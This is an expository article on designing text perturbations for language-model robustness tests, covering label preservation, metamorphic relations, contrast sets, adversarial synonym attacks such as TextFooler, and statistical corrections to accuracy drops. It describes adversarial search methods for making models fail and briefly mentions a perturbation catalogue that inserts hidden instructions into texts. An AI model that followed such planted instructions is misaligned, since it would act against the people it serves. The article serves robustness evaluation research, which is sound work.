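# Design Criteria for Text Perturbation Functions in Robustness Tests of Language Models

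## What a perturbation test is and what it assumes

A perturbation test measures how much a language model's performance changes when its input text is altered. The tester takes a set of texts with known answers, alters each by a fixed procedure, such as adding typing errors, and compares the model's score on the altered texts with its score on the originals. Researchers run such tests because people often type text with errors, while benchmarks, the standard question sets used to rank models, consist mostly of clean text.

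Perturbations can lower a model's score substantially. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, replaced letters with their neighbours on the keyboard, and the score of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, dropped from 93.1 to 76.3 on a task that sorts questions by type. Much stronger models still lose points. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tried several word-level edits (typos, split words, stray spaces) on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The most harmful edit on each benchmark lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and that of GPT-5, with reasoning set to the minimum, by an average of 9.3. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with downloadable parameters, lost 21.6 points when stray quotation marks, spaces or line breaks surrounded the prompt.

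A perturbation function *g* turns a clean text *x* into a perturbed text *g(x)*. It has settings, such as the share of words it changes. The label is the correct answer for a text on a given task. It may be a category, such as "positive" for a favourable film review, or a sentence of free text. *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2021) shows what eight such functions do to a single sentence, and four of them appear below.

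| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| None | His quiet and straightforward demeanor was rare then and would be today. |
| Keyboard typo | His quiet and straightforward demeanor was rarw then and would be today. |
| Spaces added or removed | His quiet and straightforward demean or was rare thenand would be today. |
| Letters replaced by digits ("leet") | His qui3t and strai9htfor3ard d3m3an0r 3as rar3 t43n and 30uld 63 t0da4. |
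| Shuffled words | quiet would and was be and straightforward then demeanor His today. rare |

A reader understands the version with the typo immediately and the version with digits after some effort. The shuffled version contains all the original words but no longer reads as a sentence.

The usual summary of a perturbation test is the accuracy drop, which is accuracy on the clean texts minus accuracy on the perturbed ones. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 film reviews into positive and negative and gets 900 right, then gets 840 right after a typo function has altered them. The accuracy drop is 90% − 84%, or 6 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues subtract clean accuracy from perturbed accuracy and call the result robustness, so this model would score −6, and a lower score means a more fragile model. The drop is a net figure, so the 60 lost answers could be 80 that went from right to wrong and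 20 that went from wrong to right. Each such change on a single item is called a flip, so that would be 100 flips.

### From a lower score to a fragile model

The six points are a fact about two scores. To conclude from them that the model is not robust, the tester needs four premises:

1. The tester knows the label of every perturbed text.
2. The perturbed set differs from the clean set by the edit and by nothing else.
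3. The edit represents the inputs that the test is about.
4. The fall is larger than chance would produce.

If any of these is false, the same six points have another explanation.

A tester usually carries the old label over to the edited text, which is safe only if the edit is label-preserving, meaning that the correct answer stays the same. If an edit turns 30 favourable reviews into unfavourable ones and the model classifies all 30 correctly both before and after, the scoring script still counts 30 errors, so half of the six-point drop comes from the tester's outdated labels. Moradi and Samwald expect character-level edits to preserve meaning in most cases but warn that some word-level edits change it. They recommend that testers drop or relabel any perturbed text that no longer fits its label. Whether a label still fits also depends on the task. One of their edits turns a question about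 which planet is known as the red planet into one about which planet is *not* known as the red planet. The label stays correct if the model has to sort questions by type, but not if it has to answer them.

The requirement that the sets differ only by the edit can fail because clean texts may already contain it. Zhang and colleagues found this with a function that doubles punctuation marks. Reviewers on Yelp, a site for rating restaurants and shops, already write "awesome!!", so the researchers left that edit out of their analysis of the Yelp data. Suppose a model scores 90% on reviews without doubled punctuation and 80% on reviews with it, and 40% of the clean reviews already have it. The clean score is then 86% and the perturbed score 80%, so the test shows a six-point drop even though doubled punctuation lowers the score by ten points. The design criterion of distinguishability guards against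 this by requiring that some stated observer be able to tell perturbed texts from clean ones.

An edit can also change more than the property being tested. Romanou and colleagues had a language model paraphrase their benchmark questions and found that the paraphrases did comparatively little harm to scores, and sometimes raised those of open-weight models. Those models may handle rewording well, but the paraphrasing model may also have put the questions into standard wording that is easier to answer. The researchers leave both explanations open.

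Whether an edit is realistic depends on what the test is for. Few customers write to their bank in leet, but people do disguise letters to get insults past a content filter. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) describes much earlier work with paraphrases, irrelevant context and punctuation noise as "largely theoretical", and bases its own typing errors on the QWERTY keyboard. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) makes a similar complaint about adversarial and synthetic edits in English. Its typo generator follows the keyboard layouts of particular languages, and human judges checked that the typos looked real. Some evidence from image recognition supports this concern. In *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) cite work in which robustness to artificial changes gave little or no protection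 against naturally occurring ones, and they note that few researchers had examined the question for text.

Adversarial perturbations, in which the tester searches for an edit that makes a particular model fail, depart most sharply from ordinary input. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) defines a successful one as an edit that fools the model while meeting linguistic constraints, such as preserving meaning or grammar, changing few characters, or looking unaltered to a reader. In the paper's opening example, changing "film" to "films" in a scathing review switches a classifier's prediction from negative to positive. A typo function involves no such search, because it applies the same rules whichever model is tested. Random typos can therefore be used to estimate how often a typo does damage. A successful attack proves that a damaging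 edit exists but doesn't measure how often anyone would type it.

Searching for edits that make a model fail also makes the original labels less reliable, because the search will find some edits that change the right answer. When Morris and colleagues tightened the constraints of an attack called TextFooler so that its edits better preserved meaning and grammar, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Most of the apparent fragility had depended on edits that the stricter constraints excluded.

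The remaining possibility is that the drop is due to chance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes data noise, which arises because another sample of questions would have given another score, from prediction noise, which arises because a model may answer the same question differently on a second try. For data noise, the standard error of an accuracy *p* on *N* texts is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). If the 90% and 84% scores are treated as coming from unrelated sets of 100 reviews, their difference has a standard error of about 4.7 points. The drop would have to exceed 9.3 points to pass the customary 5% significance test, so six points could easily be chance. With 1,000 reviews, the threshold falls to 2.9 points.

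Treating the clean and perturbed texts as unrelated sets makes the threshold too high, though, because every perturbed text has a clean original. Wang recommends paired comparison for two models on the same questions, and the same calculation works for one model on two versions of each text. If 8 of the 100 answers go from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right, the threshold is 6.1 points, so the six-point drop still falls just short. With 1,000 reviews and the same proportion of flips, the threshold is 1.9 points. Automatic generation is the design criterion that helps most, since a function that needs no manual work can produce thousands of items.

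Testing more items does not show whether the edit changed the model's answer on any particular one. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) point out that a tester who asks once, edits the prompt and gets a different answer learns little, because the model draws each answer from a probability distribution and might also have answered the unedited prompt differently a second time. They instead draw many answers to both versions. They compute how similar the answers to the unedited prompt are to one another and how similar those answers are to the answers to the edited prompt. They then shuffle all the answers between the two groups many times to see how often chance alone yields a gap as large as the one observed. Romanou and colleagues ran each test only once, so they treat the variation within a question as an upper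 bound on what the edits caused.

### The criteria of Zhang and colleagues

Zhang and colleagues set five conditions for edits meant to simulate real-world noise. The edits must be non-adversarial and label-consistent. A program must be able to generate them at scale, without access to the model's internal structure. The feature an edit introduces must be absent from the original data.

Most of these criteria correspond to the premises above. Label consistency keeps the labels valid, and the absence of the feature preserves the contrast between the two sets. The ban on adversarial edits keeps the test closer to ordinary input, though an edit can meet this criterion and still be unrealistic, as leetspeak did. Generation at scale provides a large enough sample. The inference doesn't depend on working without the model's internals, but doing so lets a tester run the same edits on a commercial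 model available only through its maker's servers.

The researchers chose these conditions for their own experiment, which also trained models to detect each edit, so every edit had to leave a trace. They excluded swapping gender words because nobody can tell whether a text has been swapped. Other robustness tests can use edits that leave no trace. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language systems. One of its tests changes the place names in tweets to airlines, for example from Cuba to Canada. The edited tweet looks like any other, but the test still works because it compares the model's answers to the two versions, and a different destination should not change the tweet's sentiment. Google's commercial sentiment service failed this test in 20.8% of cases in late 2019.

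### When the answer should change

Ribeiro and colleagues call the Cuba-to-Canada test an invariance test, in which the tester makes a label-preserving edit and expects the same answer. CheckList also has directional expectation tests, in which the tester expects the answer to change in a stated way. If the tester appends "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline, the predicted sentiment should not become more positive. If the tester replaces England with Turkey in one of two duplicate questions about England's population, a system that detects duplicate questions should stop labeling them as duplicates.

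Both kinds come from metamorphic testing, a technique that software engineers devised for programs whose correct output is hard to determine. Its central notion is the metamorphic relation, a stated relation that a system's outputs on a text and on its altered version should satisfy. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication: if the inputs stand in a certain relation, the outputs must stand in another. With *f* for the model, an invariance test has the form

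*x′* = *g(x)* ⇒ *f(x′)* = *f(x)*,

and a directional test replaces the equals sign on the right with whatever change the tester expects, such as "differs from" or "is no more positive than".

Checking a relation of this kind takes less information than measuring a drop in accuracy. The tester has to know how the correct answers to the two texts relate, but not the answers themselves, so any unlabelled text will do. In an example from Cho and colleagues, GPT-4 had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. It first answered "neutral", but after a paraphrase of the input it answered that the sentence did follow. If the paraphrase is faithful, at least one answer is wrong. However, a model that gives the same wrong answer twice passes the test. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines a metamorphic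 relation as a necessary condition of correctness, which means that breaking it indicates a fault but satisfying it does not prove that either answer is correct.

Cho and colleagues found 191 such relations in 44 earlier papers, most of which require the output to stay the same. They used 36 of them to run about 561,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, all models from before 2025. The average failure rate was 18%. The rate was 11% for leet spelling and 18% for swapped characters, compared with 27% for replacing words with their antonyms, which should change the answer. The highest rate, 80%, came from exchanging the two parties in a one-way relation, which should reverse the relation, as when the parent becomes the child.

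We can't safely infer that models handle required changes worse than noise, because some reported violations are false alarms. For example, replacing a word in a passage with its antonym may not change the answer to a question about the passage, so the test can report a violation when the model correctly keeps its answer. Cho and colleagues checked 937 reported violations by hand, across both kinds of relation, and judged only about 60% of them to be real faults. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an article from the same research group, attributes the difficulty of avoiding false alarms to the ambiguity of language.

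Tests that expect a change are still needed, because a classifier that labels every text positive passes every invariance test. Only an edit that should change the label will expose it. In their survey, Wang and colleagues call the two lines of work complementary and want researchers to pursue both.

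## Keeping the label and keeping the meaning

A label-preserving edit keeps the correct answer the same, while a meaning-preserving edit leaves a text that a reader takes to say the same thing as the original. As Wang and colleagues point out, the two definitions compare different things. Meaning preservation is a relation between two texts, while label preservation is a relation between two answers, so it depends on which question the tester asks. If ℓ(*x*) is the correct label of *x* on a given task, an edit *g* preserves the label of *x* when

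ℓ(*g(x)*) = ℓ(*x*).

This condition does not involve a model. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) attributes ℓ to a "labeling oracle", an imagined judge who always gives the true answer.

Many testers check that a perturbation preserves a text's meaning so that its label stays correct. Morris and colleagues explain that if the meaning stays the same, the right answer should too. This holds when the label depends only on meaning, but some labels also depend on wording. The converse, that a text keeps its meaning if it keeps its label, fails more often because most labels depend on only a small part of the meaning.

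### Four combinations

| Edit | Task | Meaning | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rare" → "rarw" | Sentiment | Kept | Kept |
| "why" → "wherefore" | Dating the English | Kept | Changed |
| "saw it on Friday and loved it" → "saw it on Saturday and loved it" | Sentiment | Changed | Kept |
| "riveting" → "baffling" | Sentiment | Changed | Changed |

Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Swapping "why" and "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a passage but can change its label, because writers used "wherefore" far more often centuries ago. The same is true of any task about the form of a text. For example, a typo changes the correct output of a spelling checker but not the sentiment of a review.

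On the dating task, an edit can change a text's meaning and leave its label correct. Morris and colleagues also change Shakespeare's line about a summer's day to one about a winter's day. The meaning is different, but the English is as old as before.

The change from "riveting" to "baffling" is a real output of TextFooler, the synonym-swapping attack described earlier. It changed a review's description of what the film's makers deliver from "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label switched from positive to negative, and this counted as a successful attack, although a reader might well judge the new sentence negative too.

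The kind of edit does not determine whether the label and the meaning are kept. Chen, Ji and Evans give an example of a synonym swap that changes the meaning, from "the whole race of human kind" to "the whole competition of human kind". They also give an antonym swap that keeps the label in a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. "The weather is great, we should go out and have fun" supports the conclusion that we should have some outdoor activities. Changing "great" to "bad" does not affect this, because the support comes from the second half of the sentence.

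A tester who uses human judges to check either property must choose the question carefully. Morris and colleagues criticise studies that ask how "similar" two texts are, because people may call two sentences similar even when they differ by one decisive word. Morris and colleagues instead ask judges whether the changes preserve the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and require an average of at least 4. To check label preservation, the tester can show judges only the edited text, ask for the answer, and see whether it matches the original label.

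### One edit, several tasks

Shuffling the words of a sentence often leaves its sentiment readable. *Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020) scrambles a sentence about a film's thrilling performances, and anyone who sees "thrilling" in the result can guess that the writer was pleased. But shuffling can also reverse the sentiment, as when "good, not bad" becomes "bad, not good".

Word order matters more in paraphrase detection, where a system decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. Shuffling the Quora question "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" produced "marijuana can cancer How you smoking give lung?" Pham and colleagues hold that a system should no longer call this a duplicate of a properly formed question. They also swapped pairs of nouns, which produced "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" This question is grammatical but has a different meaning.

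They tested classifiers built on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, three language models from 2018 and 2019. For each task they kept only items the classifier had answered correctly, balanced the two labels, and shuffled one sentence per item. The classifiers' answers still matched the original labels on 84.0% of the film reviews and 83.2% of the Quora pairs.

A score of 84% is fairly good for the reviews, where most labels still apply after shuffling, but the nearly equal 83.2% is poor for the Quora pairs. Half of those pairs were duplicates, and if shuffling turns every one of them into a non-duplicate, an ideal classifier would score only 50% against the old labels. To score 83.2%, the classifiers must have still labeled at least 66% of the original duplicates as duplicates. Swapping two nouns changed their answers even less often, and 86.9% still matched the old labels.

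A patient reader could perhaps unscramble the marijuana question and reasonably call it a duplicate, but shuffling can destroy the meaning of other sentences, even within the same task. In *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024) trained a model to restore the original order of scrambled sentences. It succeeded 94.8% of the time on sentences like "Sam throws the rock", where only one order makes sense. On sentences like "Sam beats John", where either person could have beaten the other, it succeeded 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance.

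The same researchers found that RoBERTa tended to keep its answer when the order was easy to recover, although the interval around their estimate of this effect just includes zero. Its answers to yes/no questions about a passage depended heavily on how easy the order was to recover, while its sentiment predictions hardly did.

If a model's predictions don't change when words are reordered, that doesn't prove that the correct label stays the same. Pham and colleagues concluded that many tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, don't require word order. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) found a variety of tasks outside GLUE that do. Newer evidence of insensitivity concerns a model's written reasoning rather than test questions. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), models given reasoning with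 its words shuffled still scored 62% to 90% on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, but at most 2.7% when random words replaced the reasoning. Shuffling may leave the answer in a finished solution intact but leave a question without a definite meaning.

Because preservation depends on the task, Romanou and colleagues call an edit semantics-preserving when it neither changes the task's expected answer nor removes information needed to reach it. Despite the name, this is label preservation with an extra condition, which rules out edits that keep the answer key the same but leave too little information to determine the answer. For example, if a problem says that Ann has 3 apples and buys 4 more, deleting the "3" leaves the key at 7, but the correct reply is now that the total can't be determined.

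*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a benchmark of altered French inputs, applies a similar standard. Two language models reviewed every altered item and failed it if the edit introduced a difference relevant to the task, conflicted with the reference answer, went beyond the intended operation, or broke the structure of the task. They did not fail items for clumsy French or for misspellings that a reader can correct. An item passed unless there was clear evidence against it. This rule keeps more items but may let some invalid ones through.

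Swapping "he" and "she" may not change the sentiment label of a review, but it may change the answer to a question about whom a pronoun refers to.

### What invalid items do to the score

A short calculation shows the effect of getting this wrong. Suppose a task has two possible labels, and a model's accuracy against the correct labels is *a* on both the clean and the perturbed texts, so the edit has not made the model less accurate. Suppose also that the edit reverses the correct label of a share *v* of the items, but the tester still scores against the old labels.

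On the valid items the model scores *a*. On the invalid ones the tester marks it right only when it is wrong, so it scores 1 − *a*. The measured accuracy on the perturbed set is therefore

(1 − *v*)*a* + *v*(1 − *a*) = *a* − *v*(2*a* − 1),

and the measured drop is *v*(2*a* − 1). With *a* = 0.9 and *v* = 0.1, a perfectly stable model appears to lose 8 points. Testing more items doesn't help, because the error is a bias. A larger sample only makes the false drop look more certain.

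The formula assumes that accuracy is independent of whether an item's label changed. This assumption can easily fail, since an edit that reverses a label may also produce an unusually hard text. If the model's accuracy on the invalid items is *b*, the false part of the drop is *v*(2*b* − 1). With *v* = 0.1, it is 10 points when the model gets all the invalid items right and zero when it gets half of them right. When *b* is below half, scoring against the old labels overstates the model's accuracy.

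The false drop tends to be larger when there are more than two possible answers, because a wrong answer on an invalid item no longer has to match the old label. It is 8.7 points on a four-option test with the same *a* and *v*, if the model's errors are spread evenly over the wrong options.

CoLA, one of the tasks in Pham and colleagues' experiment, is an extreme case. It asks whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. The classifiers started at 100% because the researchers had kept only correctly answered items. Half of the sentences were acceptable, and shuffling makes practically all of those unacceptable, so *v* is about 0.5. The formula therefore gives a drop of about 50 points for a model that answers every shuffled sentence correctly. The measured accuracy was 50.7%, and the classifiers had labelled most of the shuffled sentences unacceptable. Pham and colleagues were measuring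 sensitivity to word order and interpreted the drop that way. Someone who read it as a robustness score would wrongly report a collapse, because the classifiers had mostly answered correctly.

Scoring edited texts against their old labels can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose both models score 90% on clean texts, and an edit reverses the correct label for a tenth of the texts. The first model classifies the edited texts as accurately as the originals, so it scores 90% against the correct labels but 82% against the old ones. The second gives the same answers as before the edit, so it scores 82% against the correct labels but 90% against the old ones.

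### Edits that change the label on purpose

If the tester replaces each outdated label with the new correct one, the measured accuracy of the stable model returns to *a* and the false drop disappears. An accuracy test therefore requires a known label, and keeping the old one is just the easiest way to have one.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) defines a contrast set as a group of texts close to a test item, each with its own correct label, which usually differs from the item's. Researchers who knew the dataset well wrote the edits by hand and relabelled the results. In one example, the task is to say whether an argument supports or opposes a claim. The argument that school uniforms emphasise social divisions opposes the claim that school uniforms should be worn. Changing "worn" to "banned" in the claim makes the same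 argument support it.

Small edits that change the right answer are meant to expose shortcuts. In one widely used dataset, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in examples where one sentence follows from another. A model can use this pattern to score well on a test set that shares it. Because the edit changes the right answer but leaves such incidental features in place, a model that relies on them will get the edited item wrong.

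Across ten datasets, models at or near the state of the art in 2020 scored 4.6 to 25.7 points lower on the edited items than on the original test sets. The edited items might have been harder, so the researchers also tested one another, with nobody answering edits they had written. On film reviews, their scores fell from 94.3% to 93.9%, while a BERT classifier's fell from 93.8% to 84.2%. On Quoref, a reading test about who or what a phrase refers to, people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1, so greater difficulty may explain part of the model's drop.

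Contrast consistency is a stricter measure that counts a model as correct only when it gets the original and all its edited versions right. It was especially informative for a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences. The phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders" but to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". The parser got 64.7% of the original attachments right and 46.0% of the edited ones. If those successes had been independent, it would have got both right in about 30% of pairs, but it did so in only 17.3%. Gardner and colleagues explain that the parser almost always attached the phrase in the same place regardless of its content, which made it right on one version and wrong on the other.

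Chen, Ji and Evans call this fault obstinacy and its opposite fickleness. With *f* for the model and *x′* for the edited text, the two are

- fickle: ℓ(*x′*) = ℓ(*x*) but *f(x′)* ≠ *f(x)*;
- obstinate: ℓ(*x′*) ≠ ℓ(*x*) but *f(x′)* = *f(x)*.

In one example of obstinacy, a question about the difference between analog and digital systems is changed to ask about their "sameness". A BERT classifier still labeled it a duplicate of a question about the main difference, and its confidence rose from 92.2% to 97.6%.

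Training a classifier to resist label-preserving edits can make it more vulnerable to label-changing ones. When Chen, Ji and Evans trained a BERT classifier to withstand synonym swaps, the success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36% to 11%, but that of antonym attacks rose from 56% to 63%. A tester who used only label-preserving edits would have missed that rise. When they trained the classifier on both kinds of edit, both rates were lower than with ordinary training, at about 26% for synonyms and 34% for antonyms.

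Obstinacy persisted in much stronger models. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, changed a phrase or so in simple Chinese puzzles so that the solution became entirely different. In one puzzle, two cars that drove towards each other now drive away from each other, so the answer to when they meet becomes "never". OpenAI's o1 fell from 86.1% on the original problems to 29.9% on the modified ones, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86.5% to 22.7%. Both models predate spring 2025. The starting scores are high because the researchers chose original problems that leading models handled well.

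Perhaps the models treated the change as a typing error and answered the likely intended question. This is a serious objection because tests with typos reward that behaviour. Yan and colleagues addressed it by adding an instruction that the problem was correct as written and that the model should follow it literally. The average loss across all models shrank only from 52.0 to 46.9 points, though o1 improved to 41.0%. The instruction also lowered one Gemini model's score on the *original* problems from 81.9% to 44.4%. In some cases the models became too strict about wording, such as questioning what "fair" meant when asked whether a game was fair.

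A perturbed problem can be scored if its new label is known, but it may not be as difficult as the original. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) distinguishes simple edits to mathematics problems, which leave the original solution method intact, from hard edits, which make that method inapplicable and require harder skills. If a model's accuracy drops on hard edits, the cause may be that it is repeating a memorised method or that the problems are more difficult. Human scores like those of Gardner and colleagues help to separate these explanations.

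Finding the new label usually takes human work. Gardner and colleagues doubt that rules can replace it, because a program that reliably changes items from one label to another would usually have to be able to do the task already. Such programs exist for formal logic. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) translate a puzzle into symbols, change an operator such as "less than" to "greater than", and recompute the answer with a solver. A language model then rewrites the affected sentence to match. Some edits reverse what a sentence says, for example by moving a blue book from the right of a yellow one to its left, without changing the puzzle's answer. Others change the answer, and the program stores the new one. The models they tested, which had at most 27 billion parameters, sometimes adapted correctly but often failed to work out the consequences of a change.

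When people write the edits, someone still has to check that the label changed. CEBaB is a collection of reviews that crowd workers edited to alter the opinion of the food or the service, after which five other workers labelled each version. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) used 529 of these pairs to test two automatic judges and deliberately included many failed edits. In 89 pairs, most of the human labellers saw no change in the opinion that the edit was meant to alter. The judges' screening rule rejected 84% of the failed edits, and 94% of the pairs it accepted were correct according to the human labels. It also rejected half of the successful edits, partly because of awkward wording or changes of meaning that the labels did not cover.

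## How often perturbed texts keep their label

The false part of an accuracy drop depends on *v*, the share of perturbed texts whose correct label has changed. Researchers estimate *v* by showing perturbed texts to people or to a language model. Published estimates differ widely, partly because studies use different edits and partly because they ask the checkers different questions.

### Synonym swaps chosen to fool a model

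Morris and colleagues examined TextFooler and a second synonym-swapping attack, GeneticAttack, which recombines altered texts over many rounds. They drew 100 successful outputs at random for each attack and dataset, and ten crowd workers rated how well each output preserved the original meaning on the five-point scale described earlier. TextFooler's outputs averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, both below the proposed minimum of 4.

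The researchers then looked for settings that satisfied the raters. TextFooler normally accepts a replacement word if its similarity to the original is at least 0.5, where 1 is the maximum. After collecting ratings at several levels of similarity, the researchers raised this threshold to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between whole passages, and added a grammar checker. The average rating rose to 4.06 and 4.18 on two sets of film reviews and to 3.94 on Yelp reviews, just short of the minimum. The attack's success rate on the Yelp reviews fell from 93.2% to 5.3%. Removing only the word threshold raised it to 74.6%, which suggests that most of the original successes relied on word pairs that people don't consider interchangeable.

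These ratings concern meaning, so they don't show how many labels changed. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) measured that more directly in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* They asked 378 adults to mark reviews as positive or negative. Each participant labelled five original reviews and five altered ones, shown one at a time, and never saw two versions of the same review. The altered reviews came from nine word-swapping attacks, and all had fooled a classifier. Participants gave 88.8% of the original reviews the label recorded in the dataset, but only 71.9% of the altered ones.

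Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28.1% of the altered reviews in a different class from the original. That figure includes ordinary mistakes, since participants mislabelled 11.2% of the unaltered reviews. The earlier formula for measured accuracy, *a* − *v*(2*a* − 1), can separate these mistakes from real changes of label if *a* is the readers' accuracy on valid texts. With *a* = 0.888 and a measured accuracy of 0.719, the share of invalid reviews, *v*, is about 22%. This assumes that every invalid review clearly expresses the opposite opinion. If the edits instead make the opinion unreadable and participants guess, *v* is about 44%.

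The table gives the results for each attack, with *v* calculated on the assumption of clear reversals.

| Attack | Altered reviews that readers gave the original label | Estimated *v* |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 43% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 43% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 33% |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 23% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 18% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 6% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 4% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 3% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 2% |

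BAE and CLARE get their replacement words from a language model that predicts what fits in a gap. This may explain their poor results, since "awful" fits the gap in "the food was ___" as well as "great" does. The last four attacks in the table showed no significant difference from the original reviews. However, each attack received only about 210 labels, and the test used a strict 1% significance level, so it could easily miss a real gap of a few points.

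Both studies tested TextFooler on reviews from the same three sources, but their results seem to conflict. The crowd workers doubted that its edits preserved the meaning, yet readers gave the edited reviews their original label almost as often as they did unaltered reviews. Both results can be true if the edits changed what a review said but not whether it was favourable. In that case, the stricter thresholds also excluded many edits that had left the label correct, and the sharp drop in TextFooler's success rate overstates how many of its attacks were invalid as tests of sentiment classification.

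Another approach is to discard invalid items instead of counting them. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) describes such a filter for a benchmark built from the outputs of many attacks. Five annotators label each altered text, which enters the benchmark only if at least four of them choose the original label.

This filter also removes some valid texts. Suppose that five people each independently label an unaltered review correctly with probability 0.888. The probability that at least four of them are correct is 5 × 0.888⁴ × 0.112 + 0.888⁵, or about 0.90, so the filter would reject about one unaltered review in ten. The remaining texts are those people agree on most readily, so a model's score on them is weak evidence about the typical output of the attacks.

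### Typos, deleted words and split words

Random edits should do less damage than these attacks, because no search selects the harmful ones. In the October 2026 version of Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues checked the four edits they considered most likely to affect meaning: typos, merged words, split words, and deleted stop words (common function words such as "of" and "to"). For each combination of edit and benchmark, three expert annotators compared 35 original questions with their perturbed versions. GPT-5, with medium reasoning, compared 100 per combination, or 2,400 in total. The annotators and GPT-5 judged whether the edit had made the answer in the key unreliable. GPT-5 found five such cases, a preservation rate of 99.8%.

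The failures occurred where an edit altered a word or symbol that expressed a logical or numerical relation or a scientific constant. Splitting a phrase such as "greater than" can change the logic of a question. Deleting "to" can make a quantity ambiguous. If a program removes both "to" and "by", "the price rose to 30 dollars" and "the price rose by 30 dollars" both become "price rose 30 dollars". All five failures came from two benchmarks and two kinds of edit. Those combinations account for at most 400 of the 2,400 items, so the failure rate within them was at least 1.25%. The typo function does not edit equations, and one that did would presumably damage more mathematics questions.

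Chance has little effect on the overall figure, since five failures in 2,400 are compatible with a true failure rate of roughly 0.1% to 0.5%. A bigger uncertainty is that GPT-5 may not have detected all the damage. Its verdicts matched the annotators' in 94% of cases, but a judge that approved everything would also reach 94% if the annotators rejected 6% of the items.

The published figures suggest that the human annotators rejected at least 5% of the items they checked. GPT-5 rejected only 0.2% of the items, so nearly all of its 6% disagreement with the annotators should consist of items that they rejected and it accepted. The annotators also disagreed with one another on about 11% of items, which can happen only where at least one of them saw damage. Romanou and colleagues do not report the annotators' rejection rate, so it has to be inferred. The inference fails if GPT-5 was much stricter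 on the annotated items than on the rest, or if the annotated sample contained deliberately damaged questions, like the bad paraphrases that the researchers planted in a separate check.

Invalid items can account for at most 0.2 points of a measured drop at GPT-5's rate, but for up to 5 points at a rate of 5%. Five points is more than half of the 9.3 points that GPT-5 lost to typos on these benchmarks.

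### Why one check finds 99.8% and another 74%

Tran (2026), in *perturber*, reports a much lower figure, 0.74, for a similar group of edits, those made at the word level. The paper presents an open-source library from IBM that applies one edit at a time from a catalogue of 68. To test whether the edits preserve meaning, Tran had the language model Llama 3.3 70B compare 313 pairs of original and altered texts. Formatting changes, padding, and changes of convention such as curly quotation marks all scored 1.00, which means the model always judged the meaning to be the same.

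Brittlebench's judge checked whether the answer key still applied, while Tran's checked whether the meaning was the same. One edit in Tran's catalogue puts an emotional appeal before a question, so a request for the capital of France begins "I'm really eager to know". The answer is still Paris, but Tran reports that the judge tended to treat such additions as changing the message.

The edits also differed. Tran's word-level group contains 15 edits, including the four that Romanou and colleagues checked. It also includes replacing words with synonyms and swapping easily confused words, such as "its" for "it's", which are more likely to change a sentence's meaning.

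The texts also differed. Tran used six short texts chosen by hand. At least one is a piece of structured data, and another is the sentence about the quick brown fox, which has no correct answer for an edit to preserve. If every edit to one of the six texts failed, the score would fall by about 17 points. Tran therefore warns that the numbers show that the method works and should not be used to rank edits. Brittlebench's items are exam questions, whose answer options can help a reader recover a damaged word.

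Finally, the judges may differ in strictness. Suppose that a share *q* of the altered texts really keep their meaning, that the judge approves a share *s* of those, and that it wrongly approves a share *f* of the others. The measured score is then

*qs* + (1 − *q*)*f*.

Tran provides an estimate of *f*. Some edits in the catalogue change the content on purpose, for example by adding hidden instructions, and the judge approved 15% of these. If *f* is 0.15 and the judge approves every text that keeps its meaning, a score of 0.74 implies that *q* is 69%. But if the judge approves only 80% of such texts, *q* is 91%, and if it approves only 74%, *q* is 100%.

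The judge may have been too strict. It gave low scores to character-level edits such as leet spelling. Tran's explanation is that these edits deliberately disturb the surface of the text, while a reader can still recover the meaning. If readers can, the judge rejected texts that people would have accepted, and it may have done the same with some word-level edits.

### Reordered reasoning and altered programs

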